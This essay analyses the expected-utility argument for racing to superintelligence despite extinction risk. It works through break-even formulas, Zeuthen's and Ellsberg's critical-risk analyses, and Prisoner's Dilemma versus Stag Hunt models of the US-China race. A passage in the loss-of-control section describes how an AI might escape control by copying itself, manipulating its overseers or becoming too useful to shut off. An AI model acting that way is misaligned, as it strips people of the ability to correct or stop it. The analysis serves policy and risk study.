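# The expected-utility case for risking extinction to gain permanent AI hegemony

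## The argument for risking extinction to win AI dominance

The expected-utility case for racing to superintelligence holds that a state should accept a risk of human extinction for a chance at world dominance. It claims that lasting dominance won through AI would be worth so much that it justifies even a large risk of killing everyone, including the state's own citizens. The argument combines a forecast common among security strategists, that the first country to build vastly superhuman AI could gain a lead nobody can undo, with a fear common among AI safety researchers, that its builders could lose control of it. It then compares the state's options by expected utility, a textbook rule for choosing between risky options.

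The argument concerns AI competition between the United States and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a narrative, well established in the United States, that the two countries are already racing. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Such slogans leave out the risk of extinction. An argument that readers can check needs a few definitions and four premises.

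### Superintelligence, dominance and loss of control

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all economically and militarily important tasks. Nobody has built it. Rendall and colleagues think it may follow soon after AGI, and suggest that it might stand as far above people as people stand above frogs or fieldmice. The interval may be short because AI systems can themselves do AI research. Each generation would help design a better successor and better chips to run it, and progress could speed up until human researchers no longer set the pace. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would be able to outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many now expect AGI within a decade. The argument does not depend on the date, so long as a leader believes that superintelligence is within reach.

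A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Nuclear weapons did not provide one. The United States alone had the bomb from 1945 to 1949, but the Soviet Union survived and built its own. *Counter-considerations on AI Arms Races* distinguishes a race for AI that could give such an advantage from earlier races over nuclear or biological weapons by its promise of complete world domination.

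Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives a detailed account of how such a lead would work in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He uses the Gulf War to show what a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can do. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and its troops were well dug in, but it lost the ground war in 100 hours. It also lost more than 3,000 tanks, while the American-led coalition lost 31. Aschenbrenner then supposes that billions of automated scientists compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of a year or two in superintelligence would then be as decisive as the coalition's edge over Iraq. He thinks it would suffice even against a nuclear power, because better sensors could find the submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could disable them, and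 missile defences could stop whatever remained. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, instead expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

Permanent AI hegemony is dominance over all rivals, gained through AI, that no one can later overturn. This is a stronger condition than a decisive advantage. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026) collects the reasons strategists give for expecting the lead to last. One is that once AI does the research, the gap between the leader and everyone else widens by itself. Another is that the leader could use its advantage to shut down all other AI programmes, by threat or by force. Aschenbrenner adds that in a dictatorship, perfectly obedient robotic soldiers and police would remove the danger of the coups and revolts that ended earlier tyrannies.

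Loss of control means that the developers can no longer direct or stop their AI. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which needs human operators, a superintelligence would act on its own, as AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) stresses, so a small error in its goals could grow into a large one inside a system more powerful than any national military. Amadori and colleagues suggest that an AI might escape control by copying itself onto hardware its developers do not hold, manipulating the people in charge of it, or becoming so useful that nobody dares to switch it off. Loss of control could lead to extinction because almost any goal a superintelligence might pursue would require energy, land and computing power, and a system indifferent to people would sooner or later take what they need to live. Some researchers who fear loss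 of control predict permanent subjugation instead of death, an outcome that Amadori and colleagues rank as similar in magnitude and just as irrevocable. The argument's basic model simplifies by counting loss of control as extinction.

### Expected utility

An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An outcome's utility is a number for how good the chooser considers it. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to carry an umbrella when there is a 30% chance of rain. Staying dry with her hands free is worth 10 to her, staying dry while carrying an umbrella is worth 8, and getting soaked is worth 0. Carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 8, since she stays dry whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so she should carry it.

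Either a lower chance of rain or a larger prize could reverse that advice. If the chance of rain fell to 10%, leaving the umbrella would be worth 9, and she should leave it. If the chance stayed at 30% but she valued free hands at 20 instead of 10, leaving the umbrella would be worth 14, and she should risk the soaking. She would still dislike getting wet as much as before, and it would still be the worst thing that could happen to her that day. The case for racing to superintelligence likewise relies on a larger prize rather than a lower risk.

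### The premises

A state in the basic model has two options. Racing means developing superintelligence at full speed, and holding back means refraining until it can be done safely. Four outcomes matter, and each letter also stands for that outcome's utility:

- **E**, human extinction;
- **S**, survival without hegemony, in which humanity lives on and no state gains permanent dominance;
- **H**, the state's own permanent hegemony;
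- **R**, a rival's permanent hegemony, with humanity surviving under it.

With these in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. The first state to build superintelligence may gain a decisive strategic advantage and, through it, permanent hegemony (H).
2. Racing to build it carries a probability p of human extinction (E).
3. A leader should choose the option with the higher expected utility.
4. H is worth so much that the gamble of racing, with its chance p of E, has a higher expected utility than holding back, which offers S or perhaps R.

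Therefore the state should race.

Premises 1 and 2 are forecasts, which a leader could in principle settle by learning more about AI. Premise 3 is a demanding rule of choice because it puts no outcome off limits. It gives even extinction a finite value, however low, which a large enough gain can outweigh. Premise 4 is a judgement of value, and a leader can accept it while agreeing that extinction is the worst of the four outcomes. How large H must be depends on p, and a short formula gives the break-even risk, the value of p at which the two options tie.

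Estimates of the danger in premise 2 differ enormously. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) puts median forecasts of total extinction at around 5% and uses 15% for a wider class of catastrophes that includes permanent loss of control. The list that Amadori and colleagues reproduce has the AI researcher Yann LeCun at 0% and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a pioneer in the study of these risks, above 95%. These figures are only a rough guide to p, the risk given that a state races, because a single forecast for the whole future averages over worlds in which states race and worlds in which they wait. The two risks could differ greatly. In a September 2026 blog post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI pursue the intended goals) and monitoring (checking that it does) well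 enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

### Who argues in this way

The first two premises come from camps that usually oppose each other. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion on AI into doctrines. Two of them work at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence. Supporters of the *dominance doctrine* predict that the first actor to build superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else, and they believe its operators will be able to control it. Supporters of the *extinction doctrine* predict that humanity will lose control of superintelligence and, most likely, die out. The two camps largely agree on how fast AI will advance, and they agree that nobody could regain control of a superintelligence that had escaped. They disagree about whether researchers will find a reliable method of control in time.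 A third group, which holds the *replacement doctrine*, expects AI to take over much human work without overturning the world order, so it considers neither H nor E a live possibility.

The expected-utility argument is for people who think that hegemony and catastrophe are both real possibilities. A strict believer in dominance would set p close to zero and would hardly need the argument to justify racing, while a strict believer in extinction would set p close to one, leaving almost no chance of winning hegemony. Plenty of people seem to fall between the two, since Amadori and colleagues observe that many experts who mainly hold the dominance doctrine also assign a significant probability to catastrophe.

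Aschenbrenner, whom they place firmly in the dominance camp, is nonetheless explicit about the danger. He argues for racing because he considers the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". Governments that understood superintelligence well enough to fear it, he argues, would also understand that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good. Each would then be tempted to break the agreement and would fear that the others were about to. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals but kept thousands of warheads, so neither could have overpowered the other by cheating and rushing to build more. An agreement to build no superintelligence would be more like an agreement to hold no nuclear weapons, under which a secret crash programme could let one side overpower the other. He therefore considers arms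 control "extremely unstable" if the race is tight.

This is not quite premise 4, because Aschenbrenner never says that hegemony would be worth a large chance of extinction, and he thinks a comfortable lead would make extinction less likely. A country two years ahead could pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to work on safety without losing its lead, while a country two months ahead could not. He wants the lead partly to make such a pause possible.

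Hunter Ash comes closer to the calculation in a 2026 social media post, quoted at length in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong essay that rejects his conclusion. Ash describes himself as about as far as possible from an AI safety advocate, but he adopts their assumptions for the sake of argument. Nuclear deterrence works because a country can build weapons without firing them, and each side refrains from firing because the other could shoot back. On the safety advocates' view, building AGI is the same act as using it, so a state that keeps its promise not to build has no way to retaliate. If its rival builds in secret and achieves "decent alignment", the rival wins outright. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless one's probability of doom is "well north of 50%". He doesn't show how he arrives at this figure or quantify the value of winning, but his claim has the form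 of a break-even risk, below which a state does better to build.

A reader's comment under the same essay states premise 4, the premise about value, more plainly than anything in Aschenbrenner or Ash. The commenter says that doom "just kills everyone", whereas victory would devote the resources of the whole reachable universe to the winner's values, so the gain from winning could exceed the loss from doom. He doubts, however, that people in power reason this way.

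### Wanting dominance and fearing a rival's

A state may race because it wants H or because it fears R. These motives would lead to different choices if the state were certain that its rival would never build superintelligence. A state moved only by fear would stop racing, but one that wants hegemony for its own sake would continue because it would still prefer H to S.

Some official language expresses the first motive. In the foreword to a July 2025 AI policy, quoted in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026) that begins from an executive order committing the United States to "sustain and enhance" its global dominance in AI. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of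 an "eternal 1991", which AI Frontiers interprets as a permanent version of the American position after the Soviet collapse. Even here the motives are mixed, since Trump's sentence begins with competitors racing to exploit the same technologies. Technological dominance also need not mean permanent rule over other states.

More often the speaker has a rival in mind. Ash's argument concerns only what happens to the side that refrains. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney summarises a forecast by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the AI data company Scale AI, that great powers will fear for their survival if another state builds superintelligence alone. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear Fallacy* describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe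 but fear the other side getting it first even more. Both keep racing because the risk of ruin falls on everyone while only one side can win the prize. *Nuclear Fallacy* describes this logic in order to find a way out of it.

Aschenbrenner is motivated mostly by fear. He says he worries about dictators because he wants people to remain able to correct their mistakes, and he thinks a Chinese victory could end that. His worry does not rest on a belief that American values are better, since he says he does not know what the right values are. Once an American win was certain, he would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits if it accepted limits on the technology.

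The difference matters for premise 4 because it changes which outcome must justify the risk. For a state that wants dominance, H must be far better than S. A state that fears defeat may be satisfied with S but still want to race, because holding back might bring R. AI Frontiers assumes the second kind of state when it describes the United States and China as caught in a "trust dilemma", in which both would prefer mutual restraint and each will race only if it believes the other is racing.

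## How large the hegemony payoff must be

The easiest state to analyse is one that wants dominance for its own sake and has nothing to fear from a rival. If it holds back, it gets S for certain. If it races, it gets H with probability 1 − p and E with probability p. Few real governments have such a safe alternative, and the expected utilities change if a rival races anyway. But this state's only reason to gamble is the payoff from hegemony, so its case shows how large that payoff must be.

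### The break-even formula

Racing has the higher expected utility when

(1 − p)H + pE > S

Subtracting E from both sides and collecting terms gives

(1 − p)(H − E) > S − E

Here S − E is the distance from extinction up to survival, and H − E is the distance from extinction up to hegemony. The payoff ratio h is the second distance divided by the first, (H − E)/(S − E). Since survival is better than extinction, S − E is positive, and dividing both sides by it leaves the inequality pointing the same way:

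h > 1/(1 − p)

A leader who already has a value of h in mind can solve for p instead. The break-even risk is (H − S)/(H − E), which equals 1 − 1/h. Racing is better below that risk, and holding back is better above it. For the woman with the umbrella, h was 10/8, or 1.25, and the break-even chance of rain was 20%, so she should carry the umbrella at 30% and leave it at home at 10%.

| Extinction risk p | Chance of surviving the race | h must exceed |
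|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 1.01 |
| 10% | 90% | 1.11 |
| 25% | 75% | 1.33 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10% | 10 |
| 99% | 1% | 100 |

The required ratio is the reciprocal of the chance of survival, so it rises slowly at first and then steeply. Raising p from 1% to 50% roughly halves the chance of survival, so the prize must be about twice as large. Raising p from 90% to 99% cuts the chance of survival from 10% to 1%, so the prize must grow tenfold.

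Even alarming forecasts therefore require only a modest h. A leader who took the 5% median forecast of extinction as p would need h above 1.05. At 15%, the figure for a wider class of catastrophes, h would have to exceed 1.18. Only a leader whose estimate was close to Yudkowsky's 95% would need an h of about 20.

These numbers are larger than they look, because h is measured in units of S − E, the difference in value between human survival and extinction. At p = 10%, hegemony must be better than survival without it by a ninth of that difference. For a leader who cared only about the lives of the roughly eight billion people now alive, a ninth would equal nearly 900 million lives. It is not obvious that hegemony is worth that much more than sharing power.

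### Why the ratio starts from extinction

Saying that one outcome has twice the utility of another is meaningless unless the zero point is specified. Suppose one strategist assigns utilities of 0 to extinction, 50 to survival and 100 to hegemony, while another assigns 100, 150 and 200. The ratio of hegemony's utility to survival's (H/S) is 2 for the first and 1.33 for the second, yet both would make the same choice at every level of risk because the differences between the outcomes are the same. If a third strategist sets extinction at −100, survival at 0 and hegemony at 100, H/S is undefined.

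Measured from extinction, h is 2 in all three cases and the break-even risk is 50%. Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change h because the constant cancels in the subtraction, and multiplying every utility by a positive number doesn't change it because the number cancels in the division. Temperature works the same way. Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as ten, as the Fahrenheit equivalents of 68 and 50 show, but a rise of twenty degrees is twice a rise of ten on either scale.

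Payoffs should be measured from extinction because that is what the state gets if the gamble fails. If a leader comes to think extinction is worse than he had supposed, h falls, even if his view of hegemony stays the same. If the first strategist lowered E from 0 to −50 and left the other two scores alone, h would drop from 2 to 1.5 and the break-even risk from 50% to 33%. So calling hegemony twice as good as the status quo does not justify any particular risk unless one also says how far the status quo lies above extinction.

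### Weighing the gain against the loss

Some writers prefer to start from survival and compare what the state stands to gain with what it stands to lose. Let W = H − S be the gain from winning and D = S − E the loss from doom. The distance from extinction to hegemony is then W + D, and the break-even risk becomes

W/(W + D)

The payoff ratio is 1 + W/D, so the two forms are equivalent. In the second form, racing is better when W/D exceeds p/(1 − p), the odds of extinction. At a 90% risk, those odds are nine to one, so the gain must be more than nine times the loss.

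*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses this form to answer Hunter Ash, who held that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50%. The essay assigns a value of zero to a world in which nobody builds, then finds the probability of doom at which a state that expects its rival to refrain is indifferent between building and refraining. That probability is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if doom is 99 times as bad. The essay calls the first ratio fairly conservative and the second plausible. Ash's 50% follows only if the gain from winning equals the loss from doom, which means h = 2.

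The two sides therefore disagree largely about W and D. The commenter who suggested that the gain from victory could exceed the loss from doom in effect proposed an h above 2, while the essay's figure of nine implies an h of just 1.11. Neither side derives its number from anything more basic, and the algebra can't be used to determine which is right.

### A race the state might lose

The calculation so far assumes that the state wins if it survives. More realistically, a rival could win instead. Suppose the rival would hold back if the state did, but would race if the state raced. The state still gets S by holding back. If it races and humanity survives, it wins hegemony with probability w and ends up under the rival's hegemony, R, with probability 1 − w.

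Racing now has the higher expected utility when

(1 − p)[wH + (1 − w)R] + pE > S

The same two steps as before, subtracting E and dividing by S − E, bring in one new quantity. This is r = (R − E)/(S − E), the rival's hegemony on the scale that puts extinction at 0 and survival at 1. If life under the rival would be halfway between extinction and ordinary survival, r is 0.5. A little rearrangement then gives

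h > [1/(1 − p) − (1 − w)r]/w

With a 20% extinction risk, an even chance of winning and r = 0.5, dividing 1 by the 0.8 chance of avoiding extinction gives 1.25. Subtracting the chance of losing times r (0.5 × 0.5) leaves 1, and dividing that by the 0.5 chance of winning gives 2. Hegemony must therefore be at least twice as far above extinction in value as survival is. A state certain to win would need a ratio of only 1.25.

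Even with no extinction risk, the state in this example would need h above 1.5 because it might lose. With the example's 20% extinction risk, h would have to exceed 8 if the state's chance of winning fell to one in ten.

Less intuitively, the worse a state considers its rival's victory (the lower r is), the larger h must be to justify racing in this model. If the rival's rule were as bad as extinction, r would be 0 and the required h would rise from 2 to 2.5. If it were worse than extinction, say r = −1, h would have to exceed 3.5. This is because holding back brings S for certain, so only racing exposes the state to defeat. Fear of a rival favours racing only if the rival could also win when the state holds back.

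A second competitor may also raise p. The essay assumes that only the winner's AI can cause doom, though a reply beneath it grants that the analysis changes if a loser's misaligned system could too. If each side's system independently had a 20% chance of killing everyone, the combined risk would be 36%, and the state in the worked example would need h above about 2.6 instead of 2.

### Zeuthen's bargainers and Ellsberg's critical risk

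The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen used the reasoning behind the break-even formula in 1930, in a book on monopoly and economic warfare, to explain how organised workers and employers settle on a wage. Each side has made an offer and must decide whether to accept the other's terms or hold out for its own. Holding out may succeed or end in a strike. Zeuthen measured a side's readiness to fight by the greatest risk of a strike it would accept. Compared with winning its own terms, this is the side's loss from accepting the other's terms divided by its loss from a strike. For the union, it equals (H − S)/(H − E), where H is the value of winning its own terms, S the value of the employer's offer and E the value of a strike.

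Suppose the union values its own demand at 10, the employer's offer at 8 and a strike at 0. It would hold out as long as the risk of a strike stayed below 20%. If the employer values its own offer at 10, the union's demand at 5 and a strike at 0, it would run a risk of up to 50%. Zeuthen's rule is that the side willing to run the smaller risk makes the next concession, so the union gives ground. *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining* (Bishop, 1964) credits John Harsanyi with showing that such concessions end at the settlement John Nash's theory of bargaining also selects, the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. In the example, that product is 50 under the union's demand and 80 under the employer's offer, which also implies that the union should concede.

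Saraydar (1965), in *Zeuthen's Theory of Bargaining*, objected that Zeuthen's bargainers consider only total capitulation and almost perversely ignore the concessions that both have already made. The AI version of the theory shares this weakness, since it allows a state only two options, racing or holding back. If a government could also slow down a little, or agree to slow down in return for a rival's promise to do the same, a formula that compares only racing with holding back might miss its best choice.

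Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, applied the same arithmetic to nuclear war in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg 1960). In his example, the United States and the Soviet Union can each wait or launch an all-out nuclear attack. A Soviet leader who strikes first gets a known, bad result. If he waits, he gets peace unless the Americans strike, in which case he gets the worst result of all. Ellsberg defines the Soviet "critical risk" as how likely an American attack must seem before striking first looks better than waiting. It equals the payoff gap between peace and striking first, divided by the payoff gap between peace and being struck.

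Suppose the Soviet leader values peace at 100 and being struck at 0. If striking first is worth 40 to him, his critical risk is 60%, and he will wait unless he thinks the chance of an American attack is higher than that. If a surprise attack could destroy most American bombers and missiles, striking first might be worth 90. His critical risk then falls to 10%, and an ambiguous radar signal could be enough to make him fire. Ellsberg had made the point in a lecture the year before, and The Harvard Crimson's *Atomic War Possible In Spite of Danger, Ellsberg Asserts* reported his warning that Russia might not hesitate to attack if Khrushchev saw some probability of an American first strike.

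Ellsberg used the measure to argue against placing fixed, poorly protected American missiles in Europe. They would make an American first strike much more damaging, so waiting would look more dangerous to the Soviet Union and its critical risk would fall, even though the missiles would also add a little to the damage it suffered if it struck first. Submarines and hardened or mobile missiles would raise it, because they can survive a surprise attack.

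The algebra of Ellsberg's example is the same as that of the AI race, but the two options swap roles. For Ellsberg's Soviet leader, waiting is the gamble and striking is the sure thing, so a high critical risk is reassuring because it means he will tolerate a good deal of alarm without firing. For a state deciding whether to build superintelligence, racing is the gamble, so a high break-even risk is worrying because it means the state will race even when the chance of killing everyone is large.

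Ellsberg did not think the threshold settled the decision, and he called his framework "at most" a "machine for asking useful questions". He pointed out that one side's estimates of the other's payoffs could be badly wrong, that payoffs could shift quickly, and that leaders might act on impulse or lose control of their subordinates. He therefore also wanted a wide margin between the value of waiting and the value of striking. Estimates of p range from 0% to above 95%, so a leader who puts p at 15% and his break-even risk at 20% should not be confident that racing is the better choice.

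### What the utilities mean

Ellsberg's payoffs are what he calls von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, after the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book on game theory set out the idea. *Between Worlds* (Moscati and Zappia, 2024) describes utility as the "cross and joy" of economists since the late nineteenth century. People can easily say that they prefer an apple to an orange, but it is harder to say what preferring the apple 1.4 times as much would mean. Von Neumann and Morgenstern based utility on preferences among gambles. They showed that if a person's preferences meet a few conditions, one can assign numbers, called utilities, to outcomes so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

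A leader's utility for survival can be measured on a scale where extinction is 0 and hegemony is 100. These two values are arbitrary and only fix the scale, as Ellsberg notes of the values he chose. The leader chooses between certain survival and a lottery that gives hegemony with some probability and extinction otherwise, and the odds are varied until he is indifferent. If he is indifferent when the lottery gives a 60% chance of hegemony, survival is worth 60 to him. His h is then 100/60, or 1.67, and his break-even risk is 40%.

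The continuity axiom, one of the conditions, guarantees that such a tie exists. It states that if a person prefers A to B and B to C, she is indifferent between B and some lottery that gives either A or C, each with a chance above zero. If A is hegemony, B is survival and C is extinction, then anyone who obeys the axiom and prefers hegemony to survival at all must have a break-even extinction risk above zero. She must prefer to race at any risk below it, however horrifying she finds extinction. If the gain from hegemony were a millionth of the loss from extinction, she would still accept a risk of just under one in a million.

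People usually defend the continuity axiom with examples from ordinary life. Someone may cross a road to buy a newspaper, although the trip slightly raises their chance of dying, and few would call them irrational. A leader can avoid the conclusion by not wanting hegemony, in which case there is no prize to justify any risk, or by rejecting continuity and ranking any chance of extinction, however small, below every option without one. The second position is coherent, but if every option carries some risk of extinction, as is probably the case, he would have to pick the one with the least, even if reducing the risk by one in a trillion meant millions of deaths. Setting E, the utility of extinction, at minus infinity would not help, because every option with any chance of extinction would then have an expected utility of minus infinity, and a 1% risk would rank equal to a 99% risk.

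Continuity supports racing less than it may seem to, because it establishes only that some risk of extinction is acceptable, not how much. A leader who would race at a one-in-a-billion risk but refuse at one in a million satisfies the axiom. To justify racing at a 10% or 50% risk, the advocate needs a large h, and the meaning of utility makes that difficult.

An example from Ellsberg's lectures on threats shows how a critical probability can merely restate the values used to calculate it. In December 1958 an elderly woman handed a New York bank teller a note saying that she would throw acid in his face, and that somebody would be shot, unless he filled a bag with money. He gave her $3,420. Casselman, in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, puts the damage to the teller at 0 if he refuses and nothing happens, 20 if he pays and 100 if he refuses and she carries out the threat. The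 teller's critical probability is therefore one in five, and he should pay if the threat seems likelier than that to be real. But choosing 20 already set that threshold, because rating payment at 20 on a scale from 0 to 100 means that the teller would run a 20% risk of the worst outcome to avoid paying.

The case for racing has the same problem. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, a leader for whom hegemony is ten times as far above extinction as survival is a leader who would accept an extinction risk of up to 90% to get it. He cannot defend accepting that risk by pointing out that his h is 10, because the two statements are equivalent. Premise 4 of the argument, that H is worth enough to make racing better, therefore describes his willingness to gamble without giving a reason to share it. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, makes the related point that because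 payoffs and risks are subjective estimates, successful extortion is an art that logic cannot supply.

Assigning numbers can still reveal inconsistent preferences. Suppose a leader would accept at most a 10% extinction risk to move from ordinary survival to one generation of dominance and, once there, at most a 50% risk to make that dominance permanent. Survival is then worth 90% of temporary dominance, which is worth 50% of permanent hegemony, so survival is worth 45% of permanent hegemony. His h is 2.22, and to be consistent he must accept an extinction risk of up to 55% in a direct gamble on permanent hegemony. If he finds that unacceptable, he has to revise one of his earlier answers, but the theory does not determine which.

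To persuade somebody who does not already want to gamble, the advocate needs a way to measure how good the outcomes are without relying on choices among gambles. Candidates include lives saved, years of flourishing and resources under the state's control. Such a measure gives premise 4 real content, since people can argue about whether hegemony would produce ten times as many good lives. But a person can rationally refuse a gamble that raises the expected value of that measure. Casselman observes that utility cannot be read directly as money, because a fixed sum means more to a poor person than to a rich one. A family with $500,000 in savings might refuse a coin toss that would either triple the money or wipe it out, although the toss has an expected value of $750,000. That refusal is consistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. It shows that tripling the family's money less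 than doubles its utility, if the utility of ruin is set at zero.

A leader could say the same about good lives or galaxies. He might grant that hegemony would bring ten times as many as survival would and still refuse a 50% risk of extinction. Additional ones might matter less to him than the first, with bounded utility as the extreme case, or he might give the worst outcome more weight than its probability, which departs from expected utility. An advocate who thinks he is wrong has to explain why he should maximise the expected number of good lives, because the axioms of expected utility do not require it.

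## What happens if a state holds back

The break-even formula assumed that a state that holds back is certain to get ordinary survival (S). Hunter Ash's worry, and most of Aschenbrenner's, is that this outcome isn't certain. A rival may build superintelligence anyway, and then the state that waited either lives under the rival's hegemony (R) or is destroyed by the rival's mistake instead of its own. The worse the expected outcome of holding back, the smaller the prize needed to make racing the better option.

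### When the rival may race regardless

Let a be the probability that the rival races even if the state holds back. A rival racing alone might take more care, so suppose the extinction risk is 10% in that case, against 20% when both sides race. As in the earlier worked example, the chance of winning is w = 0.5 and the value of life under the rival is r = 0.5.

On the scale that puts extinction at 0 and survival at 1, holding back is worth 1 if the rival also holds back. If the rival races, humanity survives with probability 0.9 and the state gets 0.5, so holding back is worth only 0.45. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives 1 − 0.55a. Racing is worth 0.8 × (0.5h + 0.25), or 0.4h + 0.2, whatever a is, because in this example the rival always answers a race with a race. Racing is therefore better when

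h > 2 − 1.375a

| Chance that the rival races anyway (a) | Value of holding back | h must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 25% | 0.86 | 1.66 |
| 50% | 0.73 | 1.31 |
| 75% | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| 100% | 0.45 | 0.63 |

Once a passes about 73%, the required ratio drops below 1, and the state does better to race even if it thinks hegemony somewhat worse than the world as it is. At a = 1, the world as it is no longer affects the calculation, since nothing the state does can preserve it. Racing gives the state an even chance of ruling but doubles the extinction risk from 10% to 20%, while holding back makes submission nearly certain. To justify racing, the state's own hegemony need only be 1.25 times as far above extinction as the rival's.

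So an advocate of racing who is sure about the rival need not claim much for hegemony. The burden moves from the value of H to the size of a. With q for the extinction risk when only the rival races, the general condition is

h > {[1 − a + a(1 − q)r]/(1 − p) − (1 − w)r}/w

A more careless rival strengthens the case for racing. If the rival racing alone were as dangerous as both states racing, q would rise to 20% and the required h at a = 1 would fall from 0.63 to 0.5, because holding back would no longer make anyone safer.

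When the rival raced only in response, a worse view of its rule made racing less attractive. Here the effect depends on a, the chance that the rival races regardless. A state that races ends up under the rival 40% of the time, which is the 80% chance of survival multiplied by the even chance of defeat. A state that holds back ends up there with probability 0.9a. Thinking worse of the rival therefore favours racing only when a is above about 44%. A leader who says he must race because the other side's victory would be unbearable needs evidence of how likely the other side is to race regardless, as well as of how bad its victory would be.

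### Prisoner's Dilemma or Stag Hunt

The chance that a rival races depends on what the rival expects the state to do, because the rival is making the same calculation. Game theorists therefore look for Nash equilibria, combinations of choices in which neither side can gain by changing only its own.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both prefer joint restraint to a joint race. The joint race is the only equilibrium, and neither side can rely on the other's promise to hold back, since each would gain by breaking it. In a Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if both stay at their posts, but either can leave and catch a rabbit alone. Each does best by doing what the other does. If the AI race has this structure, joint restraint and a joint race are both equilibria, and both sides prefer joint restraint.

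Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts the common inference that the AI race is a Prisoner's Dilemma because companies and governments are visibly racing, since going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* argues that the type of game depends on the payoffs and the extinction risk. Winning has a payoff of W, losing to the other side's AI has a payoff of −W, and doom has a payoff of −D. If both sides build, each has an even chance of finishing first. The table sets W at 1 and D at 9, the lower of the essay's two ratios of D to W.

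| Extinction risk | The state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Hold back | 0 | −1.40 |
| 5% | Race | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| 20% | Hold back | 0 | −2.60 |
| 20% | Race | −1.00 | −1.80 |

At a 5% risk, a state does better to race whatever its rival does, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. At 20%, a state that breaks a joint pause loses 1 in expectation, but a state whose rival races still does better to race, so the game is a Stag Hunt. The game changes at the break-even risk, W/(W + D), here 10%, because a state that trusts its rival to hold back faces the same choice as a state without a rival.

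The essay concludes that in a Stag Hunt a treaty does not, strictly speaking, need enforcement, since neither side wants to cheat once it is sure of the other. Being sure is the difficulty. Applying the calculation with a to the table, a state should hold back as long as

a < 1 − (1 − p)W/(pD)

If a state puts the extinction risk at 20%, holding back is still its better choice with up to a 56% chance that its rival is cheating. At 12% the limit falls to 19%, and at 10% the state has to be certain that its rival is holding back too. Two governments with risk estimates just above 10% are in theory in a Stag Hunt, where each does best if both hold back, but they would probably race anyway because they can tolerate so little doubt about each other.

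The essay correctly argues against Ash that making defeat worse never turns a Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma. But a worse defeat does reduce how much doubt a state can tolerate. If defeat were four times as bad as victory is good, the state's tolerance at a 20% risk would drop from 56% to 33%. Ash's fear of defeat is therefore a reason to want better verification, though it doesn't show that an agreement is impossible.

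The result could reverse if the loser's AI could also cause doom. When each side's system has its own independent chance p of killing everyone, a state that enters the race adds a second risk of extinction to the one its rival creates. With D at nine times W, holding back would be the better choice, even against a rival certain to race, once p exceeded one in nine. Game theorists use the name Harmony for a game in which restraint is best whatever the other side does. Whether the AI race could be one depends on how fast the first system could disable its competitors, and people who expect a decisive strategic advantage must assume that it could do so very fast.

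### The trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes an argument with the same structure, starting from the racers' own assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put survival first. A rival that believes this has good reason to stop an American project before it finishes, because it otherwise expects to lose its nuclear deterrent. It might use cyberattacks, or strike data centres and chip factories in the hope of keeping the war limited. The advantage is decisive only if capabilities advance too fast for anyone to catch up, and Katzke and Futerman think developers would be most likely to lose control in those conditions.

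This last point constrains the expected-utility argument because h and p must come from the same forecast. A leader cannot combine a high h from a forecast of explosive progress with a low p from a forecast of gradual progress.

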